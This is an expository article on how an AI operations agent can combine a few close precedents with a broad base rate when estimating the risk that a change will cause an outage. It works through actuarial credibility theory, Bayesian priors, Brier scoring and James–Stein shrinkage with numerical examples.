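# How an AI agent should weigh a few close precedents against a broad base rate

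## When a few precedents and a base rate disagree

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, for instance by running commands on a company's servers. Before acting, an agent often needs to estimate how likely the action is to go wrong. It can usually base the estimate on a few very similar past cases or on how often things went wrong in a large population of less similar ones. Insurers have worked on combining the two since at least 1918, and many of the methods an agent needs come from them and from weather forecasters.

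In an invented example, an operations agent must decide whether to apply a configuration change to a service, one of the separately running programs (such as login, search and payments) that make up a large online system. Across all services, 4% of such changes cause an outage. This is the *base rate*, or how often an outcome occurs in a broad population of cases. This service has had three earlier changes, one of which caused an outage. These three changes are *precedents*, past cases with known outcomes that closely resemble the present one. The *group* is the narrow set containing the present change and its precedents, here the changes to this service.

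The risk of an outage is one in three (33%) based on the precedents alone, and 4% based on the population alone. An agent might reasonably go ahead if it believed the lower figure, but if it believed the higher one, it should probably stop and ask its *overseer*, the person or team who can approve, correct or stop it.

### What is wrong with each answer

The precedents are relevant because they involved the same code and probably the same dependencies. But with only three of them, the observed outage rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and which of these occurs depends largely on chance. Suppose every service had a true outage rate of 4% per change. Among 1,000 services with three changes each, about 885 would have no outages, 111 would have one, and 5 would have two or more. An agent that relied only on precedents would estimate the risk at zero for the first 885 services and at 33% or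 higher for the rest, and every estimate would be wrong.

An exact 95% confidence interval for one outage in three changes runs from 0.8% to 91%. The textbook shortcut uses the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies treating errors as normally distributed when samples are large. With only three changes, it gives an interval from −20% to 87%, even though an outage rate can't be negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this shortcut for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. It found Bayesian intervals and better-suited classical methods much more reliable.

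People tend to rely on the specific case anyway. In *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, the forecaster Beck describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They showed participants short personality descriptions, telling one group that these came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and another group the reverse. Participants then judged how likely a given description was to be an engineer's. They relied on the description and seemed to overlook the proportion of engineers in the pool.

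Another hundred changes would hardly move the 4% base rate, but it averages over services that may have little in common with this one, from a static help page to a twenty-year-old billing database.

In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Whitney described the same dilemma in workmen's compensation insurance. An insurer setting a premium for a machine shop can look at the average accident rate for the shop's class and at the shop's own accident record, and the two generally conflict. Whitney pointed out that if every shop were typical of its class, a bad record would be only bad luck, and the insurer could ignore it. The more the shops in a class differ, the more likely it is that a bad record reflects a dangerous shop.

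The same is true of services, so the example also needs to specify how widely services' true outage rates spread around their mean, which can't be determined from the 4% or the three precedents. A service's true rate is the frequency of outages over a very long run of changes. Two hypothetical worlds, A and B, both have a mean rate of 4%. The true rates have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in world A, where services are similar, and 12 points in world B, where they vary more. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root, so the variance between services is 0.0016 in world A and 0.0144 in world B.

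### The base rate as a number of imagined cases

Before the agent looks at the service's own record, the mean and the spread are all it knows about the service's true rate. A *prior* is a probability distribution that expresses what is known before seeing the evidence, and Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence to produce a new distribution, the *posterior*. Statisticians commonly use a *beta distribution* as the prior for an unknown rate between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b).

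The parameters are easiest to read as counts, with a as the number of imagined earlier outages and b as the number of imagined earlier changes that went well. Their sum is the prior's *effective sample size*, which *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* explains as the number of observations the prior is worth. In *Bayesian Power-Based Sample Size Determination for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Shiota, Horiguchi and colleagues (2026) write the distribution in terms of its mean p and effective sample size m, with a = mp and b = m(1 − p). Its variance is then p(1 − p)/(m + 1).

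That formula converts the spread between services into a number of cases. With p = 0.04, p(1 − p) is 0.0384. In world A the variance is 0.0016, so m + 1 = 0.0384/0.0016 = 24 and m = 23. The prior is equivalent to 23 imagined changes, of which 0.92 caused an outage. In world B the variance is 0.0144, so m + 1 is about 2.67, and the prior is equivalent to only 1.67 imagined changes, of which 0.067 caused an outage. The counts can be fractions because they only describe the shape of a curve.

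In world A, about 23% of services have a true rate below 1%, and fewer than 1% have a rate above 20%. In world B, about 77% are below 1% and about 7% are above 20%, so most services almost never break and a few break often. An outage in a short record is therefore much stronger evidence in world B that the service is one that breaks often.

The prior for a single service would be worth 23 cases in world A and 1.67 in world B even if the company had records of 100,000 changes and knew the average very precisely. These numbers measure how informative the average is about one service. Collecting more records from other services makes the average more precise without making the services any more alike.

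Each real outage adds one to the beta prior's a, and each real change that went well adds one to its b. The credibility weight, which is the share of the final estimate that comes from the precedents, depends on how many real changes there are relative to the imagined changes in the prior. Three real changes get less weight than a prior worth 23 imagined changes, but more than a prior worth 1.67.

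### How to tell a good estimate from a bad one

The outcome of a single change cannot show whether 4% or 33% was the better estimate, because both estimates allow for either outcome. Over many changes, an overseer can check *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) explains that if a calibrated model assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen.

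The *Brier score* measures accuracy more broadly. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier (1950) proposed it for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. That version gives scores twice as large because it adds the errors for rain and for no rain. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. The actual forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, while a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42. A forecaster who cannot tell one occasion from another does best by stating the base rate every time. Brier also compared a series of 85 forecasts with how often it rained, and found that it had rained only about half the time when the stated probability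 was 80% or more.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating what it actually believes, which is useful when an agent reports to people. The benchmark also measures calibration separately, because a forecaster that is good at separating events that happen from those that don't can score well and still be overconfident. Overconfidence matters when someone weighs the probability against costs.

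Applied to the example, the score shows why neither naive answer can serve as a general rule. If a service's true rate is q and the agent states p, the expected score for the next change is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The q(1 − q) is chance that no forecaster can remove, and the rest is the penalty for being wrong about the rate. For the service in question, 33% is therefore the better answer only if the true rate lies above 18.7%, halfway between the two estimates. Averaging over all services, and supposing that each has three earlier changes, gives these expected scores:

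| What the agent states for each service | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| The base rate of 4% | 0.0384 | 0.0384 |
| The outage frequency in its own three precedents | 0.0491 | 0.0320 |
| Its true rate, if the agent could know it | 0.0368 | 0.0240 |

In world A, an agent would do better to ignore the precedents than to rely on them alone. In world B, the reverse is true. The last row also shows that learning about the individual service can take about 4% off the base-rate score in world A and more than a third off it in world B.

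An agent that states 4% for everything is perfectly calibrated across the whole population, but it cannot tell a fragile service from a sturdy one. Its Brier score still looks low because the events are rare. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compares language models with a base-rate reference on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, instead of taking their raw Brier scores as evidence of skill.

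### Where agents meet the problem

The closest real-world match to the example comes from change management. *SENTRY* (Arulpragasam, Henrysson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Royal Bank of Canada that scores the risk of proposed changes. For each new request, the system retrieves the 100 most similar earlier ones and adds up points for those that caused incidents, with more points for closer matches and more serious incidents. A statistical classifier then uses the total along with other facts about the change. Financial institutions process hundreds of thousands of change requests a year, but the team had only about 183 examples of changes that caused major incidents, drawn from five and a half years.

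On a test set of 203 changes, the system caught 22 of the 35 that led to major incidents, and 55% of the changes it flagged were among those 35. That 55% overstates the chance that a flagged change will cause a major incident in daily use, because the team sampled harmless changes sparingly and so major-incident changes made up 17% of the test set. If the bank handles 200,000 changes a year, the real base rate is under two in ten thousand. With the same error rates, that lower base rate would mean only about one flag in a thousand precedes a major incident. The real share may be higher, since the harmless group included changes with minor incidents, which are probably harder to tell apart from the serious ones.

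Engineers informally judge a change partly by whether similar changes have caused incidents, according to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents in network and IT operations. The survey's minimal risk formula has terms for the size of the potential impact, novelty and test coverage, but none for such precedents.

After something breaks, an agent can search old incident tickets for a match. This is often sensible because, as *TSG Suggester* (2026) notes, a large share of incidents are recurrences with a known remedy. But many tools match on surface similarity, which *OpsAgent* (2025) criticises, and a ticket that is only worded similarly is a poor precedent. Incident tickets also aren't enough to estimate risk, because they record only the cases that went wrong. The agent has to get the number of uneventful changes from another source.

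*agent-risk* (2026) examines what run logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, justify concluding about a planned change to the agent itself. Sometimes they justify only a range of possible risks. If someone has replaced a tool or put a different model behind the same name without declaring it, the logged steps no longer represent the system that will run.

The lessons some agents store in memory can rest on even less evidence. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) condensed 290 lessons from an agent's runs into 191 guidelines, 144 of them each based on a single lesson. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to scoring methods that treat one success in one attempt like 97 in 100.

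Agents that forecast world events often have few analogues and an unclear base rate. Beck gives the example of forecasting, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, whether annual inflation would exceed 5%. It had done so in 15 of the previous 73 years but in none of the previous 30, so the base rate could be anything from 0% to about 20%. Most of those years also had nothing like a pandemic. Beck advises departing from the base rate when underlying conditions have changed dramatically and keeping it when in doubt. This advice is reasonable, but it doesn't include a number that an agent could use.

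An agent in any of these settings has to decide how much weight to give its precedents. It also has to choose which population to take the base rate from, which is known as the reference class problem. For example, the base rate for database changes is probably different from the rate for changes to all services. The agent also has to decide what to tell its overseer besides the estimate, because a probability based on three cases can look the same as one based on three thousand.

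## How the credibility formula sets the weight

Actuaries, the statisticians who set insurance premiums, combine a group's own record with the wider population in a weighted average:

estimate = Z × (frequency in the precedents) + (1 − Z) × (base rate)

Z is the credibility weight. For the service with one outage in three changes, every estimate between 4% and 33% corresponds to some value of Z, so the agent has to choose one. Actuaries do this in two main ways. The older method bases Z only on how noisy the group's record is, while the newer one picks the Z that minimises the error of the final estimate.

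### The older rule and its 1,082 claims

The older method, limited-fluctuation credibility, comes from workers' compensation insurance. *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces it to a 1914 paper by Mowbray. The actuary first decides how many claims a record must contain for full credibility (Z = 1), which means the premium is based on that record alone.

Mahler and Dean (2001), in *Credibility*, derive the most common threshold. They treat the number of claims as a Poisson variable, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events. A Poisson variable's variance equals its mean, so if a record should contain n claims on average, the standard deviation is √n, and a margin of 5% either side of the mean is 0.05√n standard deviations. A normally distributed quantity stays within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90% of the time. Setting 0.05√n equal to 1.645 gives n = 1,082,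 the expected number of claims at which a record will fall within 5% of its mean nine times out of ten.

A record with fewer than 1,082 claims gets partial credibility under a square-root rule, Z = √(n/1,082), where n is the number of claims, so a record with a quarter of that number gets half the weight. The rule uses a square root because the standard deviation of an observed frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. Multiplying a small record's observed frequency by Z makes its contribution to the estimate fluctuate as much as that of a record with 1,082 claims.

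If we count outages instead of claims, the service would need about 27,000 changes for full credibility, because a 4% outage rate would then produce about 1,080 outages. At that rate, three changes would produce 0.12 outages on average, which gives a Z of about 1% and an estimate of 4.3%. Actuaries often use the observed count instead of the expected one, and with one observed outage Z becomes 3% and the estimate 4.9%. Both estimates are the same in worlds A and B, because the rule has no term for how much services differ.

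The figures of 90% and 5% are conventions. Mahler and Dean's table of thresholds runs from 18 claims, for an 80% chance of being within 30% of the mean, to 151,367 for the strictest standard. They remark that where a situation comes up repeatedly, someone may have made the choice several decades ago. The textbook *Loss Models* objects, in its section *Problems with the approach*, that the method offers no guidance on these settings and has no underlying model to justify the weighted average.

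The same section's more serious objection is that a record's weight should depend on how reliable it is compared with the base rate, but the rule measures only the record. Dean's *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* states that the derivation of the square root assumes the alternative estimate, here the base rate, has zero or negligible variance. The 4% may meet that assumption as a population average and still be a poor guide to one service. Philbrick's *An Examination of Credibility Concepts* found the same gap in a standard 1962 introduction by Longley-Cook, who wrote that credibility has meaning only in relation to the purpose of the data and the value of prior knowledge, but then gave a formula for full credibility that includes neither.

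The rule keeps premiums from changing sharply from year to year, and Mahler and Dean point out that it has been useful for decades despite its arbitrary settings. But an agent deciding whether a change is safe needs an accurate estimate more than a steady one.

### Luck within a group and differences between groups

Philbrick explains the newer approach with four people shooting at a target. Each aims at a different point, and each person's shots scatter around that point. An observer sees one shot without knowing who fired it and must predict where the same person's next shot will land. Before the first shot, the best guess is the centre of the four aiming points. Afterwards, it is between that centre and the bullet hole. The observer should move the guess a long way towards the hole if the shooters are accurate or their aiming points are far apart, because the hole then helps to identify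 the shooter.

Mahler and Dean calculate the weight for a one-dimensional version of the shooting example. With aiming points at 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a standard deviation of 12 for each shooter, the average of three shots gets a weight of 72%. If the aiming points are 20, 40, 60 and 80 instead, the weight rises to 91%. Halving the standard deviation to 6 with the original aiming points also raises it to 91%.

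In the outage example, the aiming points are the services' true outage rates, and the scatter is luck in individual changes. The *within-group variance* measures the scatter inside one group. If a service's true rate is q, and an outage counts as 1 and an uneventful change as 0, the variance of a single outcome is q(1 − q). Actuaries call the average of this variance over all groups the expected process variance. The *between-group variance* measures the spread of the true rates, and actuaries call it the variance of the hypothetical means.

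The average of q(1 − q) and the variance of q add up to the total variance of an outcome drawn at random from the population. The first is the average of q minus the average of q², and the second is the average of q² minus the square of the average of q. When they are added, the average of q² cancels, leaving 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.0384.

| Variance of a single outcome | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
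| Average within-group variance | 0.0368 | 0.0240 |
| Between-group variance | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
| Total | 0.0384 | 0.0384 |

The worlds have the same total variance but differ in how much of it is luck and how much reflects lasting differences between services. An agent that looked at only one change from each service could therefore never tell which world it was in.

### Bühlmann's derivation

American insurers were already using the formula Z = n/(n + k) when Bühlmann's *Experience Rating and Credibility* gave a general justification for it in 1967. Bühlmann noted that the formula had worked well in practice. His proof required no assumptions about the shape of the distributions involved, whereas earlier proofs had required them for at least one of the distributions.

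The derivation considers only estimates that are linear in the observed frequency. If f is the outage frequency in n precedents, the estimate is a + bf, where a and b are chosen to minimise the average of (a + bf − q)² over all services and all the records they could produce.

The error a + bf − q can be rewritten as the sum of two parts:

b(f − q) + [a − (1 − b)q]

The first part comes from luck in the record. For any given service it averages zero, so when the sum is squared and averaged, the product of the two parts drops out. What remains is

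average squared error = b² × average of (f − q)² + average of [a − (1 − b)q]²

The last term is smallest when a equals (1 − b) times the base rate. The estimate is then b times the observed frequency plus (1 − b) times the base rate, which is the actuaries' weighted average. The minimisation makes the two weights add up to one, so Bühlmann did not have to assume it.

Let W stand for the average within-group variance and V for the between-group variance. Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance due to luck by n, so the average of (f − q)² is W/n. With the best choice of a, the last term becomes (1 − b)²V. The whole error is therefore

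average squared error = b² × W/n + (1 − b)² × V

A larger b lets in more of the luck in a short record. A smaller b leaves more of the error that comes from treating the service as average. The minimum lies where the derivative with respect to b is zero, which means b × W/n = (1 − b) × V. Solving for b gives

b = V/(V + W/n) = n/(n + k), where k = W/V

This b is the credibility weight Z. The *credibility constant* k is the within-group variance divided by the between-group variance, and Z reaches one half when the number of precedents equals k.

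### The same three changes in two worlds

In world A, k is 0.0368/0.0016 = 23. Three precedents get a weight of 3/26, or 0.115, and the estimate is 0.115 × 33.3% + 0.885 × 4% = 7.4%. In world B, k is 0.0240/0.0144 = 1.67. The same three precedents get a weight of 3/4.67, or 0.643, and the estimate is 22.9%. The formula moves the precedents' 33% most of the way to the base rate in world A and about a third of the way in world B. Statisticians call this movement of a group's own figure towards the population mean *shrinkage*.

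The error formula from the derivation also gives the expected squared error of each alternative, which is W/n for relying on the precedents alone (b = 1) and V for relying on the base rate alone (b = 0). The table shows averages over all services, each with three earlier changes, and uses the expected number of outages in the square-root rule.

| How the agent estimates the true rate | World A | World B |
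|---|---|---|
| Precedents alone | 0.0123 | 0.0080 |
| Base rate alone | 0.0016 | 0.0144 |
| Square-root rule (Z about 0.01) | 0.0016 | 0.0141 |
| Credibility formula | 0.0014 | 0.0051 |

The formula gives the lowest error in both worlds, but the gain is much larger in world B. With the best weight, the error is (1 − Z) × V, so Z is also the share of the base rate's error that the precedents remove, which is 11.5% in world A and 64% in world B. The gain looks smaller in Brier scores because they also include the unavoidable randomness in the outcome of the next change. In world A, an agent using the formula would score 0.0382, against 0.0384 for one that always states the base rate, so an agent there would lose very little by ignoring a service's history. In world B, the scores would be 0.0291 and 0.0384.

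The weight that three precedents deserve therefore depends on k. An agent in world A would need about 41 earlier changes to a service before giving them the weight that three deserve in world B. The precedents alone become a better guide than the base rate alone once there are more than k of them, which happens at the 24th change in world A and at the second in world B. A policy of ignoring any history shorter than ten cases would be harmless in world A but would hurt the agent's estimates in world B. A policy of always trusting a service's own history would hurt them in world A instead.

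*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (Richman, 2026) describes credibility as an early scaling law, a rule for how performance improves with more data. With n precedents, the weight on the base rate is k/(n + k), which is close to k/n when n is much larger than k. The weight falls to 10% when n = 9k, which is 207 changes in world A and 15 in world B.

Philbrick set out to correct the idea that a high credibility weight, Z, is always desirable. Z measures the precedents only relative to the base rate, so a Z of 50% means, as Mahler and Dean put it, that the two are equally good or equally bad. In world B, the base rate is a very poor guide to any one service. The weight is therefore much higher than in world A, but the final estimate also has more than three times the squared error.

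### When the formula matches Bayes' rule

Bühlmann's formula uses two variances and a mean, whereas Bayes' rule uses the entire prior distribution. For yes-or-no outcomes with a beta prior, the two give the same answer. If the prior has parameters a and b (now the counts of imagined outages and uneventful changes), and x of n real changes caused outages, the posterior mean is (a + x)/(a + b + n). This equals

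[n/(n + a + b)] × x/n + [(a + b)/(n + a + b)] × a/(a + b)

which is the credibility formula with k = a + b. The variances lead to the same k. If the prior has mean p and effective sample size m = a + b, the between-group variance is p(1 − p)/(m + 1). Subtracting that from the total of p(1 − p) leaves a within-group variance of p(1 − p)m/(m + 1), and the ratio of the two is m. The credibility constant is thus the prior's effective sample size. In world A the agent adds one outage in three changes to 0.92 outages in 23, and 1.92/26 is 7.4%.

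Actuaries call this agreement *exact credibility*. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* lists other pairs of distributions for which it holds, including Poisson claim counts whose rates follow a gamma distribution and normal measurements with normally distributed means.

Where the agreement is exact, the estimates are also calibrated for every possible record, meaning that each estimate equals the average true rate of the services with that record. Of 1,000 services with three changes each, about 102 would have exactly one outage in world A, and their true rates would average 7.4%. In world B, about 51 would, with true rates averaging 22.9%. Bühlmann gives this property as a reason to prefer the Bayesian average as an estimate, because customers with the same claims record should together pay what they cost the insurer. He credits the idea to a letter from Paul Thyrion.

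For other distributions, the formula gives only the best straight-line approximation. Bühlmann proved that the line closest to the true rates is also the line closest to the exact Bayesian answers, but those answers may not lie on a line. Mahler and Dean show this with a bag of 100 dice, of which 60 have four sides, 30 have six and 10 have eight. Someone draws a die, rolls it once and asks for a prediction of its next roll. After a 7, the formula predicts 3.69. Bayes' rule predicts 4.5, the average roll of an eight-sided die, because only an eight-sided die can show a 7.

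The same can happen with outages. Suppose that 90% of services never break and the other 10% break on 40% of changes. The mean rate is still 4% and the standard deviation still 12 points, exactly as in world B, so the formula's estimates don't change. The correct ones do:

| Outages in three changes | Formula, world A | Formula, world B | Exact answer with two types of service |
|---|---|---|---|
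| 0 | 3.5% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 40% |
| 2 | 11.2% | 44.3% | 40% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 65.7% | 40% |

With two types of service, a single outage proves that the service is one of the fragile ones, and further outages add no information. The formula's estimate, however, keeps rising by the same amount with each one. After two or three outages it exceeds 40%, although no service has a rate that high. Mahler and Dean warn that a credibility estimate, unlike a Bayesian one, can fall outside the range of rates considered possible. In this population, the formula's expected squared error is 0.0051, compared with 0.0034 for the exact calculation.

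*In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) presents the linear formula as a way around Bayesian calculations that are generally intractable. An agent can easily do the exact calculation for a handful of yes-or-no outcomes. Knowing the shape of the distribution is harder, since a company's records may show roughly how much services differ but not whether they fall into two types or spread out smoothly. An agent with good reason to believe in distinct types should use Bayes' rule directly. Otherwise the formula is a reasonable default, because it needs only the mean and the two variances.

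### Records of unequal size

The derivation so far treats each precedent as one outcome of the same kind, but insurance records are often yearly averages over different numbers of insured items. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives the example of a business that insured 9 vehicles in one year, 12 in the next and 15 in the third, and had 5, 4 and 4 claims in those years. The third year's average is the least noisy because it covers the most vehicles.

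Bühlmann and Straub extended the formula to such records in 1970. Their model treats each vehicle in each year as one unit of *exposure*, with the same mean and variance as every other unit in the fleet. An average over m units then has a variance of W/m. The best summary of the record weights each year by its number of units, and the credibility weight becomes

Z = m/(m + k)

where m is now the total exposure across all years. The fleet has 36 vehicle-years and 13 claims, or 0.36 claims per vehicle-year. The example's assumptions about other fleets imply a population mean of 0.5 and a k of 10. Z is therefore 36/46, or 0.78, and the estimate is 0.39 claims per vehicle. For the 18 vehicles the business has in the fourth year, that comes to about seven claims.

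An operations agent would face the same problem if its company stored only monthly outage rates. Suppose the service had one change in March, which caused an outage, and two in April, neither of which did. The monthly rates are 100% and 0%, and their plain average is 50%. Weighting each month by its number of changes gives the correct rate of one in three, and the total exposure is three changes, not two months.

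### What the formula assumes

One assumption is that the groups are *exchangeable*, meaning that before looking at the records the agent has no reason to think one service riskier than another. If it knows that a service is a database and that databases break more often, it should not start from the average for all services. Mahler and Dean add that the group must be a random draw from the population. If engineers handle routine changes themselves and pass only the worrying ones to the agent, the services it sees will have an average rate above 4%, so estimates that start from 4% will be too low.

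The true rate must also stay the same from the first precedent to the planned change. Mahler models a drifting rate in *Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters, Risk Heterogeneity, and Parameter Uncertainty*. In one example, the between-group variance is 1,000, so the covariance between any two years of a group's results would also be 1,000 if rates were stable. With drift, the covariance is 900 for neighbouring years and 729 for years three apart, and the correlation halves with about every six and a half years of separation. When rates drift, old precedents deserve less weight than recent ones, and n/(n + k) no longer holds. A rewrite of the service's code could change its outage rate far more abruptly.

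The formula requires precedents to be independent given the service's true rate. Three changes that failed or succeeded for a shared reason provide less information than three independent trials. Mahler shows that shocks common to a whole period can keep Z below a ceiling no matter how large the record grows.

The formula assumes that the base rate and both variances are known. The example stipulates them, but a real agent would have to obtain them. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* notes that actuaries sometimes choose k by judgment, using a smaller value when they want estimates to follow the record closely and a larger one when they want stability.

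Using the wrong weight can be worse than ignoring the precedents altogether. An agent that used world A's weight of 0.115 in world B would have an expected squared error of 0.0114, more than twice the best achievable. The opposite mistake, using world B's weight of 0.643 in world A, gives 0.0053, nearly four times the best achievable and more than three times the error of ignoring the precedents. The agent can avoid such mistakes only if it has a fair idea of how much services differ. Bühlmann ended the 1967 derivation by noting that nobody had yet tackled the problem of estimating the two variances from data.

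## Estimating how much groups differ

A real agent doesn't know whether its company's services resemble world A or world B. It has to estimate the two variances from the records of other services, because three changes to one service provide very little evidence of how much services differ.

### The standard estimators

*Topics in Credibility Theory* (Dean, 2005) derives the standard actuarial formulas for estimating how much groups differ, for groups with at least two outcomes each. To estimate the within-group variance, W, the actuary calculates the sample variance of each group's outcomes around that group's mean, dividing by n − 1 for a group with n outcomes, and averages the results.

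The between-group variance, V, needs a correction. The groups' observed means spread out more than their true rates do, because luck moves each of them. On average, the variance of the observed means is V + W/n, so the estimator subtracts the part due to luck:

estimated V = variance of the observed means − (estimated W)/n

In one of Dean's examples, two policyholders made 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2, 1, 0, 2 claims over four years. Their means are 0.25 and 1.25, and the variance of those two means is 0.5. The sample variances of each policyholder's yearly claims average 0.583, so luck accounts for 0.583/4 = 0.146 of the 0.5, which leaves 0.354 for V. The credibility constant k is then 0.583/0.354 = 1.65, and four years of claims get a weight of 0.71. The two estimates become 0.40 and 1.10 claims a year.

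These estimators assume nothing about the shape of the distributions. An actuary who assumes a shape can use less data. Dean gives an example of 1,000 car policies with only three-year claim totals, which don't show how much each driver's claims varied from year to year. But if claims are Poisson, their variance equals their mean, so the overall average of 0.228 claims a year is also the estimate of W. That gives a k of 11.5. A driver with no claims in three years then gets an estimate of 0.18 claims a year, and one with five claims gets 0.53.

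### Estimates of zero or below

The subtraction can produce a negative number. In another of Dean's examples, one policyholder made 0, 3 and 0 claims over three years, and the other made 2, 1 and 2. Their means of 1 and 1.67 are close together, but their yearly figures vary a lot, so the estimate of V is −1/3. Since a variance can't be negative, the actuary replaces it with zero. This makes Z zero too, and both policyholders get the overall average whatever their records. A different formula can't avoid the problem entirely, because no estimator of this variance is both unbiased and never negative (Gelman, 2006, *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*).

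Dean takes a negative estimate to mean that the data contain no evidence of a difference between the groups. That is fair, but setting Z to zero treats the groups as if they were known to be identical, which is a much stronger claim.

The outage example shows how often this could happen to an agent. For yes-or-no outcomes and records of equal length, the estimate of V is the average product of two outcomes from the same service minus the average product of two outcomes from different services. Each product is 1 if both changes caused outages and 0 otherwise, so the estimate can't be positive unless at least one service has had two outages.

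Suppose the agent has data on three changes from each of ten services, including its own, which has had one outage. Unless one of the other nine services has had a repeat outage, the estimate of how much services differ is zero or negative, and the agent ignores its precedents. The chance that it ignores them is about 92% in world A, where doing so does little harm. In world B the chance is about 76%, although the precedents should get a weight of 64% there. With 100 services, the chance in world B drops to about 5%.

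Positive estimates from a few groups are also rough. Dean compares two carpentry contractors, one with 7 claims in 7 truck-years and the other with 3 claims in 9. Without assuming a distribution for the claims, k is 2.1 and the first contractor's record gets a weight of 0.77. Assuming Poisson claims raises k to 4.4 and lowers the weight to 0.62.

Dean nevertheless concludes that a reasonable value of k should give much the same final results as the most precise one. In the outage example, this holds for moderate mistakes. If an agent's k is off by a factor of two in either direction, its expected squared error is at most 12% above the minimum in either world. But the values of k in worlds A and B differ by a factor of 14, and an agent with records from ten services often can't tell which world it is in.

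Insurers accept these estimators despite their flaws because unweighted records are worse. Van Rijn, Weber and Merz (2026), in *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating*, sort economic sectors into risk classes for group life insurance. Annual death rates among working people lie between 0.01% and 1%, so a small sector may have no deaths and land in the best class, and one death can then move it to the worst. Their method therefore applies credibility weights before sorting the sectors. When they estimate the spread of several risk measures at once, the covariances can come out larger than the variances permit, so they scale the covariances down, a repair similar to the one for negative variances.

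### Partial pooling and the 18 batters

*Empirical Bayes* estimates a prior from the records of many groups, then applies Bayes' rule to each group as if that prior were known. A *hierarchical model* instead treats the mean and spread of the groups as uncertain and gives them priors of their own. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) compares such a model with no pooling, where each group keeps its own figure (Z = 1), and complete pooling, where every group gets the common average (Z = 0). The hierarchical model pools partially, by an amount that depends on the data.

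The best-known demonstration, in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975), uses 18 major league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. It compares two predictions of each player's batting average, the share of at-bats that produce a hit, over the rest of the season. One was the player's average so far. The other moved that figure towards the average of all 18 players, with a weight of 0.209 on the player's own record. In credibility terms, k was about 170 at-bats.

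Efron and Morris measured errors on a transformed scale on which every player's early average has a variance of about 1. The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones, and shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players. A player's own average over 45 at-bats deserved only about a fifth of the weight, because major league hitters differ little in ability compared with the variation that luck produces over so few at-bats.

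The weight came from a rule that James and Stein published in 1961. Suppose there are J groups, and each group's observed mean X is normally distributed around its true mean with a variance of 1. Let m be any initial guess at the true means, and let S be the sum of the squared distances (X − m)² over all the groups. The James–Stein estimate for each group is

m + [1 − (J − 2)/S] × (X − m)

The bracket is a credibility weight estimated from the data. If the true means are normally distributed around m with variance V, the correct weight on m is 1/(1 + V), and (J − 2)/S has exactly that expected value. The farther the observations lie from m, the larger S is and the less the estimates shrink from the groups' own figures toward m. Replacing the bracket with zero whenever it is negative always lowers the estimator's expected error.

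James and Stein proved the stronger result that, with three or more groups, their estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the unshrunken figures, whatever the true means are. The expected total error is J for the unshrunken figures and 2 for the James–Stein estimates if the guess is right for every group. For the batters, Efron and Morris replaced the guess with the players' average, which changes J − 2 to J − 3 in the formula because the average is estimated from the data.

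The proof requires normally distributed observations with known and equal variances. Efron and Morris chose players with 45 at-bats partly so that the normal approximation would hold. It doesn't hold for three yes-or-no outcomes, so an agent with that little data can still use pooling, but the proof's guarantee won't apply.

### When shrinkage hurts an unusual group

The guarantee also covers only the total error across groups. For a single group, the expected squared error can be as much as about J/4 times that of its unshrunken figure, or 4.60 times with 18 players. The worst case is a group that really is far from the others, because the rule shrinks away much of its distance from the average as if it were luck.

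Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente because other seasons had shown him to be an exceptional hitter. He was batting .400 after 45 at-bats. The James–Stein rule lowered this to .290, but he hit .346 over the rest of the season, slightly closer to .400 than to .290.

They respond with a *limited-translation* estimator, which shrinks each group's estimate as usual but never moves it more than a set distance from the group's own record. One version sets the limit at 0.68 standard deviations of the player's early average. This version cuts the worst-case error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 and keeps 80% of the expected reduction in error from shrinkage. It estimated Clemente's average at .351, which was almost exactly right.

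The limit also made some predictions in the same data worse. Thurman Munson was batting .178 and went on to hit .316, and his was the largest prediction error under every method. Full shrinkage raised his prediction to .244, but the limited version raised it only to .218. Total error was also somewhat higher than under full shrinkage, although a version with a looser limit had less error than both. A limit helps when a group's extreme record reflects a real difference and hurts when the group was merely unlucky, and the record alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

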